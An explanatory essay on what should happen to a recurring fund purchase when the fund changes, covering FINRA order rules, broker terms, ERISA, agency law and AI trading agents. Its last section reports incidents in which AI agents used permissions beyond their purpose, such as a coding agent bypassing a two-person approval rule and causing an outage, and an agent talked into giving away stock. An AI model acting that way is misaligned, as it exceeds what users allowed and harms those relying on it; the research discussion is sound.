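A customer can mark an order "Do Not Reduce" to keep its limit price after a cash dividend, or "Do Not Increase" to keep its size after a split or stock dividend. "Do Not Increase" doesn't stop the broker from lowering the limit price.

For a split that turns b old shares into a new ones, the value per share that the broker subtracts from a limit price P is

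V = P × (b/a) × (a − b)/b = P × (a − b)/a.

In a 2-for-1 split, an order for 100 shares at $50 has V = 50 × ½ = $25. The limit falls to $50 − $25 = $25, and the size doubles to 200 shares. The customer would still pay at most $5,000 for the same stake in the company.

Suppose the shares were trading at $52 before the split, so the order had not executed. After the split, they trade at about $26. If the broker left the limit at $50, the order would execute at once, and the customer would pay the equivalent of $52 for each old share despite having set a $50 limit.

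The rounding rules also affect how many shares the customer gets. In a 3-for-2 split, the same order becomes one for 150 shares at $33.33. Until 2010, the broker had to round the size down to a multiple of 100, which left 100 shares and cut the order's value by a third. Brokers then began rounding to the next lowest share instead, a change FINRA proposed to reflect "the customer's initial intent" more accurately, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2009).

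A broker could use the same arithmetic to adjust an order for a reverse split. After a 1-for-10 reverse split, an order for 100 shares at $50 would become an order for 10 shares at $500. The 1994 and 2009 notices don't explain why the broker has to cancel the order instead. The reason may be that a reverse split usually gives the shares a new CUSIP, so the code on the order is no longer in use.

### When does the broker have to ask?

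The duty to reconfirm comes closest to what Maya would want from her executor, but it applies only when the broker can't value the distribution. When Standard Oil distributed its subsidiaries' shares to its shareholders in 1911, it became a much smaller business. If this rule had existed then and nobody could value those shares, brokers would have had to ask customers before executing open orders. If the shares had a market price, a broker would presumably have lowered each order's limit by the value of the distribution and left the order in force, even though the business had shrunk just as much.

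The adjustment and reconfirmation duties have four exclusions:

- orders governed by a national securities exchange's own rules;
- stop orders to buy, which take effect only once the price rises to a set level;
- open orders to sell;
- orders for securities whose issuer hasn't reported the dividend or distribution as SEC rules require.

The first exclusion makes less difference than it seems to, because Nasdaq and NYSE Arca already had similar rules when FINRA adopted this one. NASD excluded sell orders and stop orders to buy because customers may not have considered a coming dividend when they set the price. The exclusions don't apply to reverse splits, so a broker has to cancel even sell orders after one.

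### Is a monthly order an "open order"?

The rule doesn't mention recurring instructions, but there is a reasonable argument that it covers Maya's. Its definition of an open order isn't limited to the examples it gives, and her instruction to buy stays in effect until she cancels it.

But an open order ends after one purchase, while Maya's instruction produces a purchase every month. Between purchases, her broker has no order in the market. Interactive Brokers' *Overview of IBKR's Recurring Investment Feature* explains that the broker submits an order when the market opens on each scheduled date and lets it lapse at the close. Under E*TRADE's *Automatic Investing Agreement*, the company creates orders from the customer's plan. The adjustment formulas also need a limit price and a number of shares, and Maya's order has neither. The rule is therefore better read as covering each monthly order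 while it is open, but not the instruction behind it.

This hardly matters for an ordinary split, because $200 buys four shares at $50 or eight at $25. It matters more when a company distributes something that nobody can value. The broker would check with a customer who had a limit order, but Maya's next $200 purchase would go through without a check.

A one-off order can also expire sooner than a recurring one. At Robinhood, a limit order that is good until cancelled expires after 90 days. Robinhood's *About recurring investments and orders* tells customers to enter a start date for a recurring investment but mentions no end date. Charles Schwab's automatic investment form has spaces for an end date and for each fund's name and symbol, so anyone who later compared the name with the symbol could notice if the symbol had passed to another fund.

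### What the platforms' own terms provide

The rule probably doesn't cover recurring instructions, so the customer has to rely on the platform's terms. The table compares the American platforms above with Plynk's *Recurring Transaction Agreement*, the page *What happens if the stock is suspended or becomes unavailable to trade?* from the British app Freetrade, and UBS's fund account in Switzerland.

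| Platform | Event | What happens to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers | Reverse split, merger or delisting | The broker cancels it |
| Robinhood | A trade restriction when the purchase is due | It may pause automatically |
| Freetrade | The instrument is suspended or unavailable | Purchases fail until the customer removes the instrument |
| UBS | The bank no longer supports a fund after a merger, closure or restructuring | No more purchases until the customer changes the instructions |
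| E*TRADE | Any event, at the company's discretion | The company may cancel it |
| Plynk | None listed for changes to the instrument | It continues, and the customer has to monitor it |

Interactive Brokers seems to have borrowed wording from FINRA. Both texts begin "When a pending order involves a security that is the subject of" a reverse split, but the broker adds mergers and delistings and applies the sentence to recurring investments. A reverse split therefore ends an order like Maya's, even though her $200 would buy about the same stake as before. If she didn't notice for a year, $2,400 would stay uninvested. The broker promises to warn customers three business days ahead if they are short of money, but it doesn't mention a warning when it describes these cancellations.

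Whether a corporate action interrupts a standing purchase at Robinhood depends partly on timing. According to *Mergers, stock splits, and more*, Robinhood temporarily blocks trading in a stock while it processes a corporate action. A weekly purchase that falls due during the block may pause, but nothing in these terms would interrupt the order if the block begins and ends between purchases. Robinhood converts existing shares on the company's terms, so it treats holdings and future purchases separately, as the crypto exchanges did with MATIC.

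A Freetrade customer can put several instruments into one recurring order. If one becomes unavailable, Freetrade notifies the customer, who has to remove it and confirm how to divide the money among the rest. UBS is stricter and makes no further investments while an unsupported fund remains in the customer's instructions. If Maya divided her $200 between NWTR and a bond fund and NWTR merged, under UBS's rule the bond fund would apparently get nothing either until she changed the percentages. That is inconvenient, but she is more likely to notice that the whole plan has stopped than that one fund is missing.

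If an E*TRADE customer doesn't have enough money for every planned purchase, the company creates the smallest orders first, and orders of equal size alphabetically by the security's name. Even renaming a fund could therefore affect which one the customer buys.

Plynk warns that recurring investments "require ongoing monitoring by you" because prices fluctuate. Its agreement covers missed payments in detail, including switching a plan off after three failed attempts in a row, but has no clause about mergers or a changed strategy.

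### What happens to a savings plan when a European fund merges?

A fund manager can merge an exchange-traded fund (ETF) without each investor's consent. Amundi (2023) told investors in a Lyxor fund that the fund would merge automatically into Amundi MSCI Pacific ESG Climate Net Zero Ambition CTB on a set date, without needing their prior approval. The new fund's name alone is good reason for a saver to compare the two funds' indexes.

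A fund merger settles what happens to existing units, but the savings plan is a separate arrangement with a bank, broker or insurer. At UBS, if a merger ends the bank's support for a fund, purchases stop until the saver picks other funds or changes the percentages. The German insurer Continentale's *Information zur Einstellung eines Fonds* says that the company gives affected customers detailed information about a successor or possible replacement. Its example is an Amundi MSCI World ETF that closed on 20 February 2025. The insurer published the change 23 days earlier, on 28 January, so a monthly saver would have made at most one more purchase in the old fund.

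Neither company's explanation shows that new purchases automatically move to the surviving fund after a merger. At UBS, the instruction to buy ends in practice, even though the existing units carry over into another fund. A merger could therefore stop a Swiss savings plan even when it would not cancel a gift in a Florida will.

### Retirement plans can move a member to a new fund

In many American workplace retirement plans, employees choose funds from a menu and contribute part of each paycheck. If the employer removes a fund from the menu, employees can't keep buying it. Congress addressed this in section 404(c)(4) of ERISA (in Title 29 of the U.S. Code), the main federal law on private employers' retirement plans.

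The people who run a plan generally aren't liable for losses that result from a member's own control over the account. Section 404(c)(4) lets the plan treat the member as still in control after a change of menu if it meets these conditions:

- The plan moves the member's account into remaining or new options that replace the old ones.
- The stated characteristics of those options, including risk and rate of return, are "reasonably similar" to those of the old ones.
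- The administrator sends written notice 30 to 60 days before the change, compares the old and new options, and explains what will happen if the member does nothing.
- The member hasn't given contrary instructions before the change takes effect.
- The old investments were themselves the result of the member's own control.

Suppose Maya also has a plan at work, where she chose NWTR from the menu, and her employer replaces it with AQUA on 1 July. To meet section 404(c)(4), notice of the change has to go out between 2 May and 1 June. A separate Labor Department regulation normally requires notice of a menu change 30 to 90 days ahead. A notice sent on 15 April would satisfy that regulation but would be too early for section 404(c)(4).

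If Maya ignores the notice and AQUA is similar enough, the plan can move her savings into it and treat the result as her choice. Her broker couldn't do that with her monthly order, because she never authorised it to buy AQUA. The difference is partly justified, because she chose from a menu that her employer could change, and leaving retirement savings in cash for years could cost her a lot. Her silence also isn't enough on its own, because the law requires the plan to find a similar fund and send her a comparison.

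It is less clear whether this covers her next contribution. Section 404(c)(4) refers to reallocating "the account", while the next paragraph, on default investments, refers to "contributions and earnings", so Congress could have mentioned contributions in the first provision if it had meant to include them. On the other hand, the notice has to explain how the account "will be invested", which could include money that arrives later. A plan has to send new contributions somewhere once NWTR has left the menu, and a member who receives a notice about AQUA would probably expect them to go into AQUA too.

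A "reasonably similar" fund may also lack the feature that made a member choose the original. The statute names only risk and return as characteristics to compare, though it doesn't limit the comparison to them. If Maya had picked NWTR because it excluded a company she boycotts, AQUA could match its risk and return but hold that company, and she would refuse it.

### Do any of these rules respond to strategy, supply or fees?

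Interactive Brokers, Robinhood, Freetrade and Plynk don't list a change in strategy, supply rules or fees as a reason to stop a recurring order. UBS mentions restructurings, but only when it no longer supports the fund afterward. E*TRADE could use its discretion to stop an order for any of these reasons, but it doesn't have to.

Rule 5330 doesn't cover some changes in supply that matter to a buyer. It requires brokers to adjust open orders for a 2-for-1 split, which dilutes nobody. If the company instead sold the same number of new shares to outsiders, the sale would dilute existing holders, as the reissue of CRO did, but the rule would require no adjustment.

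Section 404(c)(4) has a similar gap. The plan compares risk and return only once the employer has decided to replace one investment with another, so it makes no comparison if NWTR moves from water utilities to toll roads but stays on the menu.

Robinhood considers a fund's strategy when deciding which instruments customers can buy automatically. It doesn't support recurring investments in leveraged funds, which borrow to magnify an index's returns, or inverse funds, which rise when an index falls. It excludes them because they are designed for short-term trading. It also generally requires a share price above $1 and a company value of at least $25 million. It doesn't say whether it rechecks existing orders if an ordinary fund becomes a leveraged one.

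The clearest clause of this kind is in Charles Schwab's *Schwab One® Account Agreement* (2025). The agreement lets the broker automatically move a customer's uninvested money into a money market fund, which holds short-term debt and aims to keep each share worth $1. If the fund can no longer keep each share at $1, the customer authorises Schwab to sell all the shares and return the proceeds to the account. The clause applies the description reading and goes further than stopping purchases. It is workable because anyone can check the $1 value and the customer has agreed in advance where the money should go.

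The same agreement's rule on silence is very different from ERISA's. If Schwab discontinues the arrangement for a customer's cash, it can choose another and treat the customer's failure to reply to its written notice as acceptance. The new arrangement doesn't have to be similar to the old one. This rule is easier to defend for cash awaiting investment than it would be for Maya's monthly purchase of a water fund.

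Brokers have a practical reason to act on splits and delistings rather than changes of strategy. An issuer announces a split with a date and a ratio, which software can apply to every order. A change of strategy is described in several pages of text, and how much it matters depends on why each customer bought the fund. But a broker could forward the fund's 60-day notice to everyone with a recurring order, and include a button to pause the order, without judging how much the change matters.

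## What does agency law require of someone who carries out the order?

Suppose Maya had asked a friend, Ben, to place her purchases instead of setting them up in an app. In March she arranged for him to trade in her account and told him to buy $200 of NWTR on the first of every month, and he agreed. That makes Ben her agent, which in law means someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under their control. If the fund then moves into toll roads, Ben can't justify his July purchase just by citing Maya's March instruction.

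American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, in which a private body of judges, lawyers and professors summarizes judge-made law. It isn't legislation, and a state's courts can depart from it.

### Why the date of the purchase counts

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has authority for an act if, when he does it, he reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that she "wishes the agent so to act". Maya's words in March may be Ben's only evidence, but he has to ask what he can reasonably believe from them on 1 July.

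Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, explains how Ben should interpret those words. If he knows what Maya means by an instruction, her meaning governs. Otherwise he must read it as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context, the circumstances he has notice of and his duty of loyalty to her. So under the Restatement, whether the symbol, object or description reading applies can vary from order to order. If Maya told Ben in March that she wanted to own waterworks, he should follow the description reading, even though her instruction mentioned only a ticker.

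Under section 3.09, Ben's authority also ends, even if Maya says nothing, when something happens from which he should reasonably conclude that she would no longer agree to the purchase. Section 8.09 forbids an agent to act outside his authority, so if Ben knows that Maya wanted waterworks and that the fund has sold them, he breaches his duty by buying, even though he is doing exactly what she said. The same section requires him to obey her lawful instructions, but the two duties don't conflict because he must first interpret those instructions under section 2.02.

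His authority to carry out the standing order would end once he had notice of Maya's death, whereas a will takes effect only when its author dies.

A purchase Ben makes without authority may still bind Maya. She told her broker that Ben may trade in the account, and under section 2.03 the broker can rely on that as long as it reasonably believes he has authority. Maya would then have to accept the toll-road units and seek to recover any loss from Ben.

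### What the agent may infer

Section 2.02 authorizes an agent to perform acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Ben might argue that Maya's objective was to own waterworks, that NWTR no longer owned any, and that buying AQUA was therefore necessary. This is a better argument for substitution than any based on the words of the order.

Two examples in Open Casebook's *Agency Law* suggest that authority to carry out an order doesn't extend to related acts the order doesn't require. In the first, a hypothetical, the owner of a bicycle shop asks an assistant for a cup of coffee, and the assistant charges a $12,000 espresso machine to the owner's account. The machine would meet the owner's wish for coffee for years, but the assistant probably had no authority to buy it. In the second, a real case from Nebraska, Manda Baker let her son Frank Koricic sign the papers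 for her admission to a nursing home. He also signed an optional agreement to take any dispute to arbitration instead of court. The court held that he had authority to sign only the papers required for admission.

By the same reasoning, Ben may follow NWTR to the ticker WATR, because he can't carry out the order any other way. Buying AQUA would require a new choice among many possible funds, which Maya hasn't made.

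Open Casebook adds a version in which the assistant reads in a trade magazine that shop owners usually want their assistants to fetch coffee, and buys a $5 cup. The assistant probably lacks authority here too, because the belief comes from the magazine and not from the owner. An exchange would have a similar problem if it redirected orders from MATIC to POL because a survey showed that most customers would want the switch. The survey would be good evidence about customers in general, but no particular customer would have told the exchange that they wanted it.

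Maya could give Ben more freedom in advance, for example by telling him to buy "this fund or any successor". DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, explains that an agreement about what an agent may do can be effective without spelling out every outcome. The law is stricter about consent to disloyalty. Under section 8.06, the principal must consent to a specific act, or to a type of act she could reasonably expect, and the agent must first disclose the material facts. If AQUA's managers secretly paid Ben to move Maya's money there, her general permission to buy a successor wouldn't excuse the payment.

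### "Buy no more horses"

DeMott, a law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, calls an agent "an extension of the principal". Some other fiduciaries, such as trustees, are substitutes who use their own judgment about a person's best interests. If Ben thinks water utilities are a poor investment, he can tell Maya so, but he has to keep buying them if she still wants them. And if he knows she would refuse toll roads, he has to stop buying, even if he expects them to do better.

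In an earlier essay she imagined a menagerie owner who tells her buying agent, "Buy no more horses." Suppose a dealer offers the agent a zebra. If the owner gave the instruction because the stables are full, she presumably doesn't want a zebra either. If she gave it because visitors are bored with horses, she might be delighted. An agent who knows the stables are full and buys the zebra anyway, because a zebra isn't a horse, has followed the owner's words but ignored what she meant. Ben does much the same if he buys toll roads because the ticker is still NWTR.

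If the menagerie's agent doesn't know the reason for the instruction, it is sensible to ask. DeMott stresses that a principal keeps the power to control the agent and can give new instructions along the way, and asking lets the owner use that power. Acting on a guess would be harder to justify when the owner is a phone call away and the dealer will still have the zebra tomorrow. Spending Maya's $200 can be delayed just as easily.

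Sometimes an agent should follow an order literally. If Maya has read about the toll roads and tells Ben to carry on, he has no doubt left to resolve and must buy, even if he thinks the purchase is unwise.

### What the agent must tell the principal

Section 8.11 of the Restatement, in Open Casebook's paraphrase, requires an agent to disclose anything he has a reasonable basis to know the principal would want to have. That can include facts that don't affect his authority. If NWTR raised its fee from 0.20% to 0.75%, Ben might still reasonably believe that Maya wanted the fund, but he should tell her about the increase, especially since most of the extra cost would fall on units she already owned.

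The table applies these rules to Ben's next purchase. The answers are inferences from the rules, and a court could disagree about the doubtful ones.

| What Ben knows | May he buy? | What should he tell Maya? |
|---|---|---|
| The fund is now called WATR and has the same holdings | Yes, under the new ticker | The new ticker, at a convenient time |
| The fund has moved into toll roads, and Maya wanted waterworks | No | The change, as soon as he learns of it |
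| The fund has moved into toll roads, but he doesn't know why she chose it | Not safely, so he should ask first | The change, as soon as he learns of it |
| The fund has raised its fee to 0.75% | Probably, unless she chose it for its low cost | The new fee, before the next purchase |
| The fund has moved into toll roads, and Maya has told him to continue | Yes | Any further change |
| Nothing, and he had no reason to look | Yes | Nothing yet |

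If the fund gives advance notice of a change, Ben should pass it on at once and not wait for the effective date.

How hard Ben has to look for changes depends on what he agreed to do. If Maya has the fund's letters sent to him, he can hardly claim he didn't know about a change because he left the letter unopened. If he agreed only to place the order once a month, he probably doesn't have to study prospectuses.

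### Advisers and brokers

Most savers use a broker or an app instead of a friend, and a professional's duties depend largely on who makes the decisions. An adviser with discretion over an account can trade without asking the client first. Under *Rupert v. Clayton*, a 1987 Colorado decision quoted by the law firm of Robert D. Mitchell, a broker who becomes a client's fiduciary must keep informed about market changes that affect the client's interests, act responsibly to protect those interests, and explain the risks of what the broker is doing. An adviser with discretion who bought NWTR for Maya every month without noticing that it had sold its waterworks would have little excuse.

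A broker that only carries out a customer's orders owes much less. The leading case is the Second Circuit's *De Kwiatkowski v. Bear, Stearns & Co.* (2002). Henryk de Kwiatkowski bet on the US dollar with currency futures, which are contracts to trade currencies at a later date. At their peak, his contracts covered $6.5 billion of currency. He lost a net $215 million between October 1994 and March 1995. His account with Bear Stearns was non-discretionary, so the firm made only the trades he authorised, apart from sales it could make to cover his losses.

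Kwiatkowski claimed that Bear Stearns should have kept warning him about his risks and should have sent him a gloomier forecast by two of its employees. A jury awarded him $111.5 million, or $164.5 million with interest. The Second Circuit reversed the award, holding that the parties to a non-discretionary account ordinarily expect the broker to have "narrowly defined duties that begin and end with each transaction". Bear Stearns had often advised Kwiatkowski, but this didn't oblige it to continue.

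The court drew on earlier decisions that gave practical reasons for this rule. A Mississippi court thought that no broker could physically tell every customer every fact bearing on every security. An Alabama court feared that customers would sue over any undisclosed fact they could claim, in hindsight, would have changed their minds.

The Second Circuit noted exceptions in which courts had held brokers liable for trading without authorisation, giving defective advice, breaking rules on risk disclosure, or withholding information "material to a particular transaction". Brokers can also owe more to customers who depend on them, such as someone with impaired faculties or so little experience that the broker in effect controls the account. Kwiatkowski, by contrast, was experienced and controlled his own account.

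### Does the case fit a standing order?

Kwiatkowski often spoke to his broker several times a day and decided on each trade, whereas Maya made one decision in March and her broker has been trading on it ever since. The court in the Alabama case said that a broker is the customer's agent from when the customer places an order until the transaction is complete. Maya's instruction isn't complete until she cancels it, so her lawyer could argue that the agency continues between purchases.

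Her lawyer could also point to the exception for information material to a particular transaction. News that NWTR has sold its waterworks is material to the July purchase in a way that a general forecast about the dollar isn't. Kwiatkowski didn't claim that Bear Stearns had withheld such information about any trade, so the court didn't need to decide how far the exception reaches.

But Maya chose the fund without a recommendation from her broker, and an agreement like Plynk's tells customers to monitor their own recurring purchases. Kwiatkowski had also signed agreements that made him responsible for his investments, and the court gave those agreements considerable weight. So Maya's broker would probably win, especially if nobody there knew about the toll roads. Her case would be stronger if the broker had read the fund's notice, understood why she was buying, and said nothing.

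The SEC's Regulation Best Interest, which brokers have had to follow since June 2020, requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending a trade or strategy. It doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't require the broker to monitor the account afterwards unless the broker has agreed to. FINRA's rule on open orders doesn't fill it either, because it deals with events such as splits and dividends. The Restatement defines an agent as a person, so software can't owe Maya an agent's duties, and any duty would fall on whoever runs it.

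### The case for buying without asking

The best argument against inferring what Maya wants, or asking her, is that she may have set up the order to protect herself from second thoughts. Suppose NWTR costs $100 a unit, falls to $60 for six months, and then returns to $100. If the order keeps running, she buys 1,200 ÷ 60 = 20 units in six purchases during the slump. If she panics and stops the order, holds the $1,200 in cash and invests it after the recovery, she gets 12 units, which is 8 fewer and leaves her $800 worse off.

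Maya may have known in March that she would want to stop at $60. If so, an agent who consults her wishes during the slump is consulting the impulse she wanted the order to overrule. Even a polite question does harm, because it invites her to reconsider a decision she had arranged not to revisit. Literal execution also protects the agent. If Ben's authority depended on Maya's unspoken wishes, she could keep the purchases that made money and disown the ones that didn't.

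On DeMott's account, agency is a weak way to bind oneself because the principal stays in control throughout. Under section 3.10, she can revoke the agent's authority whatever the two of them agreed, and the revocation takes effect once he has notice of it. Suppose Maya makes Ben promise in March to ignore any call from her during a crash. If she calls when the price is $60 and tells him to stop, he has to stop.

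The Restatement recognises some powers that their creator can't revoke, but these protect somebody else, such as a lender who needs security for a loan. Maya's order protects only Maya. To bind herself, she would need a different arrangement, such as a trust with terms she can't change or an account she can't stop paying into.

Agency binds a principal more firmly towards outsiders. Her consent, once given, "continues to lurk", as DeMott puts it, and can commit her to later transactions she would by then prefer to avoid. This partly answers the worry that Maya could disown losing purchases. She can't undo a trade just because she had privately changed her mind, and Ben's authority depends on what he could reasonably believe when he bought, not on what she says after seeing the result.

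The reply shows that Ben can't hold Maya to her order against her will, but not that he should look for signs that her will has changed. If she told him in March that she would feel like stopping in a crash but wanted him to keep buying anyway, he can reasonably believe during the crash that she wants him to buy. Section 2.01 then gives him authority to buy without calling her. An order can be a useful defence against panic even though she is free to cancel it, because cancelling takes effort.

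### Is news about price different from news about the instrument?

The agent could compromise by ignoring news about price and responding to material changes in the instrument. Maya knew in March that the price would move. By choosing a fixed sum every month, she decided to buy more units when they were cheap and fewer when they were expensive. She made no decision about what to do if the fund sold its waterworks, because she had no reason to expect a sale.

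An example from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong counts against a strict version of this rule. A principal wants an agent to buy silver, and the price doubles overnight. The agent might reasonably infer that his authority has ended or that he should suspend it, although the silver is the same. The inference is strongest if the principal ordered a fixed quantity, because the cost then doubles too. Maya's order is capped at $200 a month, so a price rise gives Ben much less reason to think she would withdraw it.

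Price can also be evidence about the instrument. LUNA lost almost all its value in May 2022 because the stablecoin that Daniel had bought it for failed. An agent who treated the crash as only a change in price would have missed that failure. A very large fall is therefore a good reason to check whether the instrument has changed, but if it hasn't, the agent should keep buying.

The principal also chose to ignore some changes in the instrument, as when an index fund replaces one of the companies it holds. The distinction between price and instrument is only a starting point for an agent who knows little about the principal's reasons, and anything the principal has said about those reasons should override it.

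With that qualification, the compromise preserves most of the protection Maya wanted. Prices change every day, but a fund like hers might change its strategy once in several years, so Ben would rarely have to disturb her. He can also ask about the toll roads without mentioning that the fund is down 40%. If the notice arrives during a crash, she may still cancel because she is afraid, not because she objects to toll roads, and he would have to accept her decision.

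## When should an AI agent keep buying, pause or ask?

Ben can open a fund's letter and phone Maya. In 2026 some American brokers also began letting AI agents place recurring trades. These agents run on language models, which can read a fund's letter too, but whether an agent reads it before the next purchase depends on what the broker built and what Maya told the agent.

### What the brokers' agents can do

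The investing app Public lets customers describe a plan in ordinary English and turns it into an "Agent", which runs on a schedule or when a condition is met. One sample instruction from Public (2026) is to reinvest Verizon dividends in VOO, up to $2,000 a quarter. If the customer leaves something out, Public's AI asks about it before proposing a plan. Its sample questions cover which assets to buy, how much to spend, when, and from which account, but not why the customer wants the asset. Nothing runs until the customer approves the plan, and the customer can edit, pause or delete it later.

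Public's *Agents* says that once a plan is approved, the Agent runs it the same way every time and does "nothing more, nothing less". Public therefore uses the AI to interpret instructions mostly before the first purchase. If Maya approved a plan to buy $200 of NWTR every month and the fund moved into toll roads, the Agent would presumably keep buying.

Robinhood's product is more open-ended. On 27 May 2026, Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to its trading system. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT can read all of a customer's accounts but trade only in a separate account. It can trade without asking for confirmation if the customer has told it to. Robinhood warns that agents may act on outdated information and holds the customer responsible for every trade.

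Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools agents had when they could buy only shares. They can now trade options and crypto too, according to the comparison site Finder. One tool finds the ticker for a company's name, another returns the price for a symbol, and a third checks whether the symbol can be traded. No tool on the list returns a fund's holdings, fee or investment policy. An agent using only these tools could confirm that NWTR still traded without finding out that it now owned toll roads.

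Robinhood has since added its own agent. Under the agreement for that agent, customers can create automations that run as often as every minute and place trades without prompting them. If a customer turns trade approvals off, an automation can keep trading until the customer pauses or deletes it. A monthly automation like this would be a standing purchase order carried out by an AI agent. In August 2026, however, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* still listed scheduled trading as "coming soon", and approvals were on by default.

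Not many people use these accounts yet. The Information reported that Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 of them by early July, about one for every 400 customers, and that some customers seemed to want them mainly for research.

A fixed plan like Public's won't buy AQUA unless Maya chooses it, but it will keep buying NWTR even though the fund has changed. A general-purpose agent could read the prospectus every month, but it might misread it or act on its own guess about what she wants. If a broker allowed it, Maya could leave the purchases to a fixed plan and have a language model monitor the fund, with permission only to pause the plan and write to her. A mistake by the model might then delay a purchase, but it couldn't buy her a fund she never chose.

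### Developers' rules on literal and intended meaning

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidelines telling their models to look beyond the literal words of an instruction. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell a model to consider the user's underlying intent and the context as well as the wording. If the user's goals are unclear while the model is acting on their behalf, it should be cautious and try to limit irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, tells its model Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the goals behind them and the user's unstated standards.

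Both documents therefore count against buying toll roads just because the ticker is still NWTR, but the warning against liberal readings counts equally against buying AQUA.

Because stopping has drawbacks, the constitution also says that on long tasks Claude should look for ways to ask questions while it keeps working, and save its pauses for just before a destructive or hard-to-reverse action. A $200 purchase of a listed fund is fairly easy to reverse, but a year of such purchases is harder to undo, and selling can cost money and trigger tax in either case.

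A standing purchase order keeps running until someone cancels it, which fits badly with a rule OpenAI added in 2025. Under that rule, a model working with a lot of autonomy should first agree on limits with the user, including which side effects are acceptable, such as spending money. Those limits should include a timer or something similar, so that the activity stops by default unless the user renews it.

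These documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, but a model may not behave that way. They may also have little effect on a product like Public's, where software could carry out an approved plan without a model rereading the instruction.

### Have researchers tested an agent whose asset changes?

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. In 44 incidents, an agent used a user's permission for activities beyond its original purpose, or after the conditions under which the user gave it no longer held. The agents had high autonomy in 28 of these. In one, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a cloud service offline for about 13 hours. In another 56 incidents,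 an agent's behaviour drifted over repeated use. For example, a Claude model that ran an office vending business for three weeks let customers talk it into giving away stock until the business went broke.

The 44 incidents are closer to Maya's case, because her permission also continues after its original conditions no longer hold. But Kiro did something new with old permission, whereas Maya's agent would do the same thing it did in March. The 56 cases of drift involve changes in the agent, while hers involves a change in the fund. The numbers also don't measure how common either failure is, since the databases contain only publicly reported incidents.

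In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for user complaints. A language model found 6,623 descriptions of failures and sorted them into 23 categories. In 35 of these, or 0.5%, an agent had failed to adapt when circumstances changed during a task. This category would include Maya's toll roads, but the low figure is poor evidence that such failures are rare. Coding agents dominated the posts, and many coding tasks end within hours, before much can change. Users also have to notice a failure before they can complain about it, and the language model found only about two-thirds of the failures that human readers did.

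The researchers asked 73 experienced users about the same categories, with 14 to 17 people rating each one. How often a failure came up on Reddit barely correlated with how many raters had experienced it. The researchers also noted that aviation safety specialists use the term "plan continuation error" for sticking to a plan after events have made it outdated.

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents by turning 125 tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which the user revises the request, for instance by replacing or withdrawing a requirement. On average, eight models fully solved about 60% of the tasks when they received the final request in a single message, but only about 22% when they had to work it out from the conversations with the most revisions. The length of the conversations explains little of this drop. In a separate comparison,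 the average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for a long conversation without revisions, and 0.469 for an equally long one with them.

In this test the user's requirements change while the world stays the same, which is the reverse of Maya's situation, but the results still help in deciding how to store her order. Zhang and colleagues gave one model a running list of the requirements that still applied, and its average score rose from 0.367 to 0.467, although they couldn't show that the list worked better than an ordinary recap. Even a perfectly accurate list raised the score only to 0.549 while the model could still see the old conversation. If Maya revises her order, she should therefore replace the old text, and her agent should probably start each month with only the current version, without the earlier conversation.

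*Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) comes closest to a test in which the world changes but the user's request doesn't. In its simpler cases, a user wants something that isn't available yet, such as a car at a certain price. The agent sets a reminder, and when a later update arrives, it has to report a match if there is one and otherwise stay silent. Four commercial models succeeded in 90% to 98% of these 162 cases. In 54 harder cases, the user changed the request after the first match, and the same models succeeded in 46% to 72%.

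But in the simpler cases, the agent is waiting for something to fit the request for the first time. Maya has already found her fund, and her agent has to notice when it no longer fits her request. A missed update makes the car buyer wait longer, but it leads Maya's agent to spend another $200.

None of these four studies tests an agent that keeps buying an asset after the asset has changed and the user hasn't. Researchers could easily build such a test by giving an agent an order with stated reasons, simulating a year of monthly purchases, and introducing one event partway through.

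| Event in month 4 | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Buy without asking |
| The fund gets a new ticker and keeps its holdings | Buy it under the new ticker |
| The price falls 40% and the holdings stay the same | Buy without asking |
| The fund keeps its ticker but swaps water utilities for toll roads | Pause and ask |
| The ticker passes to a chipmaker | Don't buy the chipmaker; find the old fund or ask |

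The score would need to count needless questions as well as unwanted purchases. Otherwise an agent that asked every month would get a perfect score. The researchers should also run the test twice, once giving the agent the news and once making it look for the news itself, because an agent might respond well to a change it would never have discovered.

### An order that records more than a symbol

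A sum, a date and a ticker don't tell the agent what to check, so the table gives a fuller version of Maya's order. (The identifier is as fictional as the fund.)

| Part of the order | Maya's instruction |
|---|---|
| Purchase | Buy $200 on the first of each month from 1 March 2026 to 1 March 2028. Ask me a month before the end whether to renew. |
| Instrument | The fund that had the ticker NWTR on 1 March 2026, FIGI BBG00NWTR017. If only its name or ticker changes, keep buying it and tell me in the next quarterly summary. |
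| Reason | I want to own water utilities. I'd pay an average fee to get them. |
| Baseline | 94% water utilities and 6% electricity companies; a yearly fee of 0.20%; no borrowing. |
| Keep buying | If the price moves, the fee falls, or the fund replaces one water company with another. If the price halves, check whether the fund itself has changed. |
| Pause and ask | If water utilities fall below 80%, the fee goes above 0.30%, the fund starts to borrow, or it announces a merger, a closure or a new investment policy. Also ask if you can't find current figures for two months in a row. |
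| The question | Tell me what changed, with the old and new figures, and when the next purchase is due. Leave out the price. |
| If I don't answer | Keep the money in cash and remind me every week. After a month, phone me. |
| Limits | Buy nothing else, sell nothing, and never spend more than $200 in a month. |
| New baseline | Only when I confirm the order after seeing the new figures. |

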